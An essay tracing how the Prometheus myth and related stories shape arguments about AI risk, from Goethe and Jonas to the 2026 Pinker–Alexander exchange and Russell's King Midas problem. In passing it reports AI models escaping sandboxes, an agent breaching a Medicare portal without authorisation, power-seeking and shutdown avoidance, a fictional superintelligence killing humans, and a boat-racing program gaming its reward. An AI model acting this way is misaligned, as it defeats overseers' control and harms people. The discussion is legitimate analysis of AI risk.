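The image of Prometheus as a generous rebel comes from the play attributed to Aeschylus, but later writers made him a hero of modern politics. In Goethe's poem "Prometheus", from the early 1770s, he contemptuously tells Zeus to leave alone his hut, which Zeus did not build, and his hearth, whose glow Zeus envies. He shapes human beings in his own image, to suffer, weep, enjoy themselves and ignore Zeus, as he does. Because this Prometheus makes minds, he resembles an AI developer more than the thief of fire does, though he doesn't consider whether the new race might ignore him too.

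Percy Shelley, Mary Shelley's husband, published *Prometheus Unbound* in 1820. He explains in the preface that he disliked the idea of reconciling mankind's champion with its oppressor, so in his version the tyrant Jupiter falls. Prometheus takes back his curse on Jupiter before the fall, and afterward people live without kings, classes or nations. Prometheus does not take the throne and plans instead to retire to a cave with Asia, whom he loves. The Stanford Humanities Center's *A Tale of Two Prometheuses in Many Parts* connects the drama with the radical philosophy of William Godwin, Shelley's father-in-law.

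In the foreword to his 1841 doctoral dissertation, Karl Marx called Prometheus the most eminent saint and martyr in the philosophical calendar. In *Capital* (1867), he compared the worker to the chained Prometheus, writing that the accumulation of capital holds the worker in place more firmly than Hephaestus's wedges held Prometheus to his rock.

Altman's complaint about a priesthood belongs to this tradition, with the people who would restrict access in the role of Zeus. But Shelley's hero gives up power once he has won, and Marx would be unlikely to have seen a chief executive as Prometheus.

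### Marc Andreessen's complaint about the myth

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants fast progress in AI as well, but he treats the Prometheus myth as an obstacle. Under the heading "Lies", *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) includes the claim that the myth, "in various updated forms like Frankenstein, Oppenheimer, and Terminator", "haunts our nightmares". Hagy (2023), reporting for Fortune, took this to mean that we must get past our fear of it. Andreessen does not say this outright, but much later he promises to explain to people who hold the ideas he rejects that their fears "are unwarranted", so the summary is fair.

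Andreessen had given his reasoning in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for his firm, a16z. He claims that the Greeks used Prometheus to express the fear that technology will rise up and destroy us. He supposes that such stories evolved to make people take new risks seriously, but objects that they ignore the benefits and inflame emotion. The writer Virginia Postrel replied in *The Myth of Prometheus Is Not a Cautionary Tale* that Andreessen has the story backwards. She reads it as a myth of gratitude for technology. Her reading fits *Prometheus Bound*, and even in Hesiod's version the fire hurts nobody.

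A bigger fault in Andreessen's list is that it puts J. Robert Oppenheimer, a real physicist, alongside the fictional Frankenstein and Terminator. The bombs Oppenheimer helped to build killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so fear of nuclear war can be explained without a myth.

The Prometheus story dates from about 700 BC, so it also cannot explain why Americans turned against progress around 1970. In *Why the Anti-Promethean Backlash?*, Postrel (2025) cites Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, who asked why this happened when earlier periods of progress had made people demand more of it.

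Other writers use "Promethean" as a criticism. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Prometheus and the Drive to Mastery* cites the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to genetic enhancement as a "drive to mastery", and notes that many people accused of this would deny wanting total control. Andreessen comes close to admitting that he wants it when he writes, "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us."

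His case against AI doom, which does not depend on Greek myth, is that AI is code, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This argument has held up badly. By October 2026, according to Zhao's summary, Altman was describing models clever enough to escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to confine them) and break into other systems, which they could do without being alive.

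### Oppenheimer and the AI companies

Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin called their 2005 biography of Oppenheimer *American Prometheus*. Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1954, after he had opposed a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, the US Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance. The title therefore compares the bomb to Prometheus's gift of fire, and the loss of the clearance to his punishment. The comparison is loose, because Oppenheimer gave the bomb to a government rather than to mankind, and the same government punished him.

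Altman has been comparing his work with the Manhattan Project since before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". In 2019 he told Cade Metz of the New York Times that OpenAI aspired to the Manhattan Project's level of ambition, and noted that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. On Theo Von's podcast in July 2025 he compared his unease about a new model to that of the scientists who watched the first atomic test.

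Journalists have also made the comparison, in New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) and in a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. When Vanity Fair raised it in October 2026, Altman did not reject it but credited a small group of outstanding scientists and engineers rather than one man.

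Others in AI have also drawn comparisons with the atomic bomb. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used to justify his work by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the Times he had stopped saying this. That July, some of Anthropic's staff compared themselves to Oppenheimer in conversation with the reporter Kevin Roose. In January 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

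The comparison is weak on the question of who controls the work. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and President Truman decided to use the bombs. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, a16z recalls the scene in the film *Oppenheimer* in which Truman tells the physicist that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. The head of an AI company has part of Truman's role as well as Oppenheimer's, because he builds the system and decides when to release it.

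Altman has said he has "so much sympathy" for the idea that something like OpenAI should be a government project (Fortune, 2023). The founders instead set up a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety before the company's success, according to the New Yorker article excerpted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. The board could also dismiss the chief executive, according to another excerpt on Readwise. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

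The two groups also knew different things beforehand. The physicists could predict from theory roughly what they would get. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, described how a uranium bomb could work and warned that its radiation would kill civilians. When Edward Teller asked in 1942 whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, his colleagues could calculate that it would not.

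AI developers have had many warnings but no comparable theory. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was possibly the greatest threat to humanity's survival (Huxiu). In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us" (Fortune, 2023). Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, reported in September that leading figures in AI expected still more ominous behaviour within weeks or months. A month later Altman called the chance that AI ends civilisation "non-zero", which concedes the risk without estimating it. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), he treated the sandboxing of superhuman models as an unsolved problem.

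Andreessen borrows a jibe that the mathematician John von Neumann made about Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Andreessen thinks this explains why AI builders warn about their own products. It may explain some of them, but Altman gave his warning in 2015, before he had a product to take credit for. He grants that some people use talk of extinction to justify concentrating power, but replies that the risk may still be real.

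Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists petitioned Truman for restraint, but the work continued. An AI company has more freedom to stop work on its own models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed an alignment evaluation, and Altman says the company had paused training several times before so that safety research could catch up. He insists that safety, not business pressure, must set the pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

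In his 2015 email, Altman thought that stopping the whole field was almost certainly impossible. He gave this as a reason to start, because if somebody was going to build AI, it would be better if Google didn't do it first. Many of the physicists had reasoned the same way about Germany, but that reason disappeared before the bomb was ready. The AI companies have a firmer basis for the argument because their rivals plainly exist, though each company that acts on it becomes a rival that the others cite as their own reason to build AI.

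### Günther Anders on shame and imagination

The philosopher Günther Anders, a German-Jewish refugee from the Nazis, thought the bomb had exposed a weakness in everybody who makes things. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), he describes visiting an exhibition of machines in California in 1942 with a friend, "T.", who fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders decided that T. was ashamed of his clumsy body. He called this "Promethean shame", the embarrassment of having been born by accident rather than designed for a purpose, as the machines were. Unlike Goethe's Prometheus, who was proud of owing nothing to Zeus, T., as Anders saw him, would have liked to owe his existence to an engineer.

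Anders also tells a story about General Douglas MacArthur, who proposed measures in the Korean War that might have started a third world war. In the story, the authorities took the decision away from him and gave it to an "electric brain". Anders is less interested in whether the machine judged well than in the humiliation of letting it judge.

The "Promethean gap" is Günther Anders's term for the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. His examples are the hydrogen bomb, whose makers could not picture its consequences, and the bombing of cities. People can kill hundreds of thousands, he wrote, but cannot mourn them or feel enough remorse. He recommended exercises to stretch the moral imagination.

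Jason Dawsey's *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026), in Against the Current, counts AI, robotics and automation among the reasons for the recent revival of interest in Anders. The political theorist Elke Schwarz had already applied both ideas in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019). She argues that people who see AI as their superior may let their own capacity for moral responsibility waste away.

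Promethean shame concerns how people regard machines. It helps explain why an official might defer to a model, but it does not show that the model is wrong. The Promethean gap is more useful in judging risk, because it makes the builders' calm poor evidence of safety. "You get used to anything," Altman told Fortune about the burden of his job. But Anders knew what a hydrogen bomb does and complained that people could not feel it. The effects of superintelligence are in dispute, and stretching the imagination can produce a false picture of them as easily as a true one.

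### Hans Jonas and the duty to imagine the worst

Hans Jonas, who like Anders had studied under Martin Heidegger, based an ethical rule on a similar worry. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) opens with "Prometheus finally unbound". Jonas uses the image, which Shelley had treated as a liberation, to argue that science has given people unprecedented powers and the economy drives them to keep using them. He concludes that they need an ethics that will make them restrain themselves voluntarily.

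His method is the "heuristics of fear". People often learn what they value only when they imagine losing it. Murder, for example, makes them notice that life is sacred. They therefore have a duty to imagine the distant effects of a technology, and a second duty to let themselves be moved by those effects, even though the victims may not be born yet. Such fear helps to identify what needs protecting, but it cannot show that the danger is likely.

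Jonas holds that when forecasts conflict, the bad one deserves more weight than the good one. Evolution works in small steps and can correct its mistakes, while technology takes large steps that leave little time for correction. Developments also gather momentum, so people are less free to choose the later steps than the first. Above all, nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity. People can live without the greatest good, so the hope of it cannot justify such a gamble. His imperative is to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". The irreversibility argument about open weights depends on both the size of a loss and its probability, whereas Jonas holds that no benefit can make up for a credible threat to everyone.

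To apply the rule to its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would first identify the worst plausible result of a release, perhaps that many copies of the model get into systems from which nobody can remove them. It would then ask whether this could endanger humanity as a whole. If it could, the benefits to customers do not count, and the model stays in the laboratory until better evidence rules out the threat. If the damage would be severe but repairable, the rule does not apply, and OpenAI can weigh the risks against the benefits as usual. The same questions arise before training, because a model that can break out of its sandbox is dangerous before anybody releases it.

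Altman's policy of accepting limited harm but never catastrophe looks much like this. Yet he goes on building AI even though he thinks the chance of extinction is above zero. He defends this by pointing to an opposing risk, that a few companies or countries might use AI to concentrate power, which he also calls catastrophic.

That defence leads to the standard objection to precaution. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions it is supposed to require. Releasing a model might end in catastrophe, but so might withholding it, if a hostile government gets ahead or nobody finds a treatment for the next pandemic in time. A rule against any act that might end in catastrophe forbids both, so OpenAI can't use it to choose between them.

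Andreessen makes the complaint more angrily, writing that the precautionary principle would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire. He also says that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, and that slowing AI will cost lives. Nuclear power is his best example, because countries that did without it often burned coal, which kills people through air pollution. The example of fire doesn't work against Jonas, because people who lit fires weren't risking the survival of humanity.

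The best reply is to narrow the principle. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would choose the option with the least bad worst case only under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about what they could gain beyond the cautious option, and the alternatives have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), also requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. With these limits, a far-fetched scenario in which a three-month delay causes disaster no longer cancels out a well-supported one in which release does.

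This reply is enough to defend holding back one model that has done badly in its tests. It gives less support to a permanent worldwide ban, because a ban could mean giving up enormous medical gains and might take force to impose. The reply also gives up part of what Jonas wanted. He gave priority to the bad forecast because nobody can reliably estimate the odds of remote effects, but sorting realistic disasters from far-fetched ones requires estimating those odds.

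## Steven Pinker, Scott Alexander and the charge that AI doom is myth or religion

Hans Jonas thought people had a duty to imagine the worst, but the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks they do it too readily and cites old stories as a sign of this. In a newspaper essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he calls the plot that ends in "harsh payback for technological hubris" an "archetype of Western fiction". His examples are Promethean fire, Pandora's box, Icarus's flight, Faust's bargain, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and more than 250 Hollywood films about the end of the world.

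The list is part of an argument about bias. Pinker holds that nobody can calculate the probability of a very rare event in a complex system, so any figure only reflects how confident its author feels. He thinks these figures tend to be too high because people overrate dangers they can easily picture, and because commentators look serious when they predict disaster and naive when they are calm. He concedes that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risk is real.

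The myths give this argument little support. In Hesiod, the fire harms nobody, and the gods, not humans, made Pandora. Even if every story fitted, the list could not be used to tell false alarms from true ones. Many films, for example, show nuclear war ending the world, and Pinker considers nuclear war a real threat that is nowhere near solved.

Pinker's account of the Y2K bug is better evidence, because people could check that warning against what happened. Because programmers had stored years as two digits, experts predicted that computers would fail everywhere on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker says many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no trouble either. But this is one case, and a fair count would include warnings that proved correct. Scientists warned about the ozone hole, for example, which he lists among the problems the world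 has dealt with.

Pinker also argues that false alarms do harm. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, he writes, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. Dread can also make people selfish. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most people who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves". These harms are a good reason to want solid evidence before alarming the public, but they are not evidence about how likely the danger is.

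Pinker argues that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans evolved with both, he says, but engineers can design intelligence without that drive. The usual reply, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008, is that a machine could seek power without any such drive, because having more resources and not being switched off would help it towards almost any goal.

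Pinker answers that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be stupid enough to give it control without testing it. As he would expect, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after a failed test. But in the same year, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal. Testing evidently catches some faults and misses others, so the question is how much damage a missed fault could do.

### The 2026 exchange

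By 2023 Pinker had a sharper complaint. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that talk of an AI threat to human existence is "unmoored" from biology, psychology, real AI and other knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". He thought people who make this case start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. This criticism is more useful than the list of myths because a reader can check each assumption. If an argument needs five assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 33% chance. But this calculation counts against AI doom only if there is a single route to it. Someone who thinks several different failures could lead to catastrophe has to combine the probabilities of all the routes.

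On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considered such debates a spectator sport. He apologised for any unintended offence and denied ever insulting Alexander. He still considered most AI doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips, but said that attacking an idea was different from attacking a person.

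Alexander had also accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally. Pinker was puzzled by the accusation. Whatever he posted, such remarks have the same defect as the list of myths. They explain why somebody might hold a belief but don't show whether it is true.

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He first answered Pinker's arguments, then called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker had objected that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extended from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

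Alexander answers that he needs no theory of intelligence. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, and psychologists have found a similar general factor in rats and primates.

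He also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as not being able to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he pointed out that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

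Alexander wins this part of the argument. A system can be better at some things than others, and need to learn from experiment, yet still be better than people at nearly everything. But he has shown only that AI will probably become very capable. To argue that it would cause extinction, he also has to show that it would have harmful goals and enough power to act on them, and his examples of sonnets and trophies don't support either claim.

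Pinker (2026) answered at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans are in its way. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

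Robbins (2026) picks out the later points of dispute in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice. Pinker calls odds of AI doom "moods with decimal points" and thinks people are safer because they supply the chips and electricity that AI depends on. Alexander expects people to hand control to the machines. Robbins has both men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

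Pinker's remark about moods repeats his 2018 point about probability. It is fair up to a point, but it applies equally to his own confidence that the probability is far lower than Alexander's one in five. In 2018 he listed AI among "exotic scenarios with minuscule or unknown probabilities", but a probability that nobody knows cannot be called minuscule.

None of these arguments about intelligence, odds and electricity requires any knowledge of Prometheus, and the 2018 claim about hubris adds nothing to them. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces a podcast with Pinker from 27 November by asking whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what superintelligence means and where the odds come from. These are the central questions in the dispute. Pinker still encourages readers to hear the forecast as a familiar kind of story by following the passage from *AI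 2027* with Tom Lehrer's comic song about everybody dying together. But Lehrer was singing about nuclear war, a threat Pinker takes seriously.

### Doom as religion

Other critics say that AI doom is a secular eschatology, a non-religious belief about the end of history that is structured like a religious one, though they disagree about what is wrong with it. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, calls the alarm a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism". He also suspects the industry of issuing scare stories to keep AI in the news and investors interested. Unlike hysteria, this second explanation doesn't require the people issuing the warnings to believe them.

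In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist turned writer Adam Becker criticizes a broader Silicon Valley faith in salvation by technology, which promises escape from death and every other limit. He treats fear of a hostile superintelligence as part of the same outlook, because people who expect a machine to save everybody can easily imagine one that destroys everybody.

The cybersecurity writer Zack Korman objects to AI doom as a distraction. The standfirst of his *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) blames the AI companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" for making ordinary dangers worse, and gives the Medicare breach as an example. This is a claim about what companies do, so evidence could settle it by showing whether OpenAI neglected routine security because its staff were thinking about superintelligence. People who fear superintelligence can cite the same breach, because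 an agent went where nobody authorised it to go, and they worry about that happening on a larger scale.

In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. By his account, they drew on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand. He thinks they may now believe it themselves.

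Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives good evidence against the simpler version of this charge, that companies invent the danger to sell products or keep out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

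The AI industry may have spread the story of AI doom and profited from it, but it took the story from outsiders. Ball himself names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking among those who had warned of AI for years, and neither ran an AI company. That would make it difficult for him to argue that academics' sincerity proves little because they absorbed the story too.

People who oppose regulating AI can use religious language too. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, the investor Peter Thiel, who is a Christian, suggested that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example. If resembling religion is enough to discredit fear of AI, it also discredits Thiel's fear of regulation.

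### Thomas Moynihan on apocalypse and extinction

The historian Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, accepts many of the resemblances but denies that they refute anything. He finds them on both sides of the debate. He compares accelerationists who want AI development to proceed without regulation to the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit, who thought they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint. He also likens the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence to the one that late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham drew between what God does and the far greater range of things God could do.

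He takes his main argument from a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology in disguise. If so, modern people had no right to present it as a product of reason. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that the idea of progress arose because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, and people began to see history as something they made themselves through accumulated discoveries. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to where history as a whole was going, so they stretched the idea of progress to provide that answer. Blumenberg considered the idea itself legitimate and blamed the stretching mostly on the religion that had raised these expectations and failed to meet them.

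Moynihan thinks the same may be true of human extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by punishing the wicked, rewarding the good and showing that history had a point. Extinction ends that order, because the beings who cared about right and wrong disappear while the physical world carries on.

The grim ending of *AI 2027* is an extinction in this sense. The AI kills people because they are in the way, regardless of what they deserve, and nobody is saved. Moynihan's distinction is less useful for the hopes that often accompany such fears. Some people who worry about AI also expect an aligned superintelligence to end disease and disagreement and fill the universe with conscious life. Moynihan admits that this looks like the Christian millennium, and that he may have stretched ideas too far in the same way in his own book on extinction.

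His account suggests two places to look for distortion. The first is the idea of a superintelligence that knows everything and can do anything, which takes its attributes from God. Pinker is right to object to that idea, but Alexander replies that his argument requires only a machine significantly smarter than people, so the objection does not apply to it. The second is the assumption that the future must be either paradise or extinction, which may also come more from theology than from evidence.

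Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, offers sceptics a better argument than calling belief in AI doom a religion. He separates the direction people expect AI to take from the speed and scale they expect, so a critic can accept that AI will increasingly automate AI research and still doubt that this will produce superintelligence within a few years. He also thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the believers as charlatans, since they include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records.

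### What the origin of a fear can prove

Even if Pinker is right that Western stories dispose people to fear technology, coming from a story does not make a belief false, just as an owner's neurotic fear of fire does not make a house fireproof. But the fear's origin can affect how much it counts as evidence of danger.

An invented example shows by how much. Before hearing what anyone fears, a reader gives a 10% chance that AI is a serious danger. The reader then learns that many people are afraid. If they would be equally likely to be afraid whether or not the danger was real, the news is worthless and the figure stays at 10%. If the chance of such fear is 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it is not, the figure becomes

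(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%.

The example can also include a laboratory test that AI models fail. The probability of failure is 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, regardless of what anybody fears.

| What the reader learns | Chance if danger is real | Chance if it is not | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear that stories would produce anyway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
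| Fear that partly follows the danger | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Failed test alone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Failed test and partly informative fear | 0.54 | 0.12 | 33% |

If Pinker persuades the reader that the fear comes entirely from stories, the reader's estimate of the danger falls from 14% to 10%, or from 33% to 25% after a failed test. It can't fall below what the other evidence supports. The fear would count as evidence against the danger only if people were more afraid when AI was safe than when it was dangerous.

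Pinker's claim does weaken the survey evidence somewhat, because if the 1,580 researchers all grew up with the same films, their answers are not fully independent. But the stories are old, so they cannot by themselves explain why alarm rose when it did. Ball traces the surge of autumn 2026 to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, who said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Old stories did not cause his resignation, though they may have made the public readier to listen to him.

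Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI over 12 months from a nationally representative sample of Americans for *From Tools to Thieves* (2025). They sorted the metaphors into 20 main types, including the tool, the brain and the thief, and used language models to score how human, warm and competent each made AI seem. Overall, the metaphors made AI seem warm and competent. Over the year, warmth rose by 41% and human-likeness by 34%. If a plot about punished hubris governed how people think about AI, colder images would be more likely. But the answers predate the alarm of 2026, and someone who calls AI a helpful tool may still fear what it could become.

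### Fictional evidence and King Midas

People who warn about AI have their own reasons to distrust stories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he brought up advanced AI, people kept mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Screenwriters choose events because they are exciting, so a film is not evidence of what would really happen. Yudkowsky thought such examples misled even people who rejected them, because those people still started from the film and adjusted their view too little.

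This is close to Pinker's point that people overestimate the likelihood of what they can picture, and it also applies to *AI 2027*. Each added detail, such as the chemical spray that sets off the biological weapons, makes the story more vivid and the exact sequence less likely. The scenario is defensible as an illustration of how a disaster might unfold, but it isn't further evidence that one will.

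AI safety writers still use one Greek myth, the story of King Midas. In the eleventh book of Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Bacchus grants Midas a wish, and he asks that everything he touches turn to gold. He is delighted when a twig and an apple turn to gold, but then his bread hardens in his hands. Nathaniel Hawthorne added the daughter who turns to gold in his retelling in the 1850s. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it the "King Midas problem" when a machine carries out the goal its makers stated rather than the one they meant.

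Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to Russell's use of Midas, because the mechanism in the story also occurs in real life. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, catching fire and crashing into other boats as it did so. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

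The Sorcerer's Apprentice, which is on Pinker's list, has the same mechanism. The apprentice tells a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, used the story in a 2017 talk to explain why a simple goal can have no natural stopping point. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket may raise its expected score slightly, and flooding the floor doesn't lower the score. The broom has no pride or wish to dominate anyone, and Soares could make the same point without the story, using a thermostat and a formula.

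Pinker would answer that a machine smart enough to be dangerous would not make such an elementary mistake about what people wanted. That is a reasonable objection to the story of the literal-minded genie, and current language models usually interpret requests correctly. But the boat program failed because its training rewarded points, not because it misread an instruction. A more capable system might accurately predict what its makers want and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens and whether developers notice in time.

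Ancient versions of the Midas story end differently. Aristotle mentions in the *Politics* that Midas starved amid his gold, and Russell's Midas dies too. In Ovid, Midas admits his mistake and Bacchus tells him to wash the gift away in the river Pactolus. Ovid's Midas survives a badly stated goal because somebody can still cancel it after he sees what it does.
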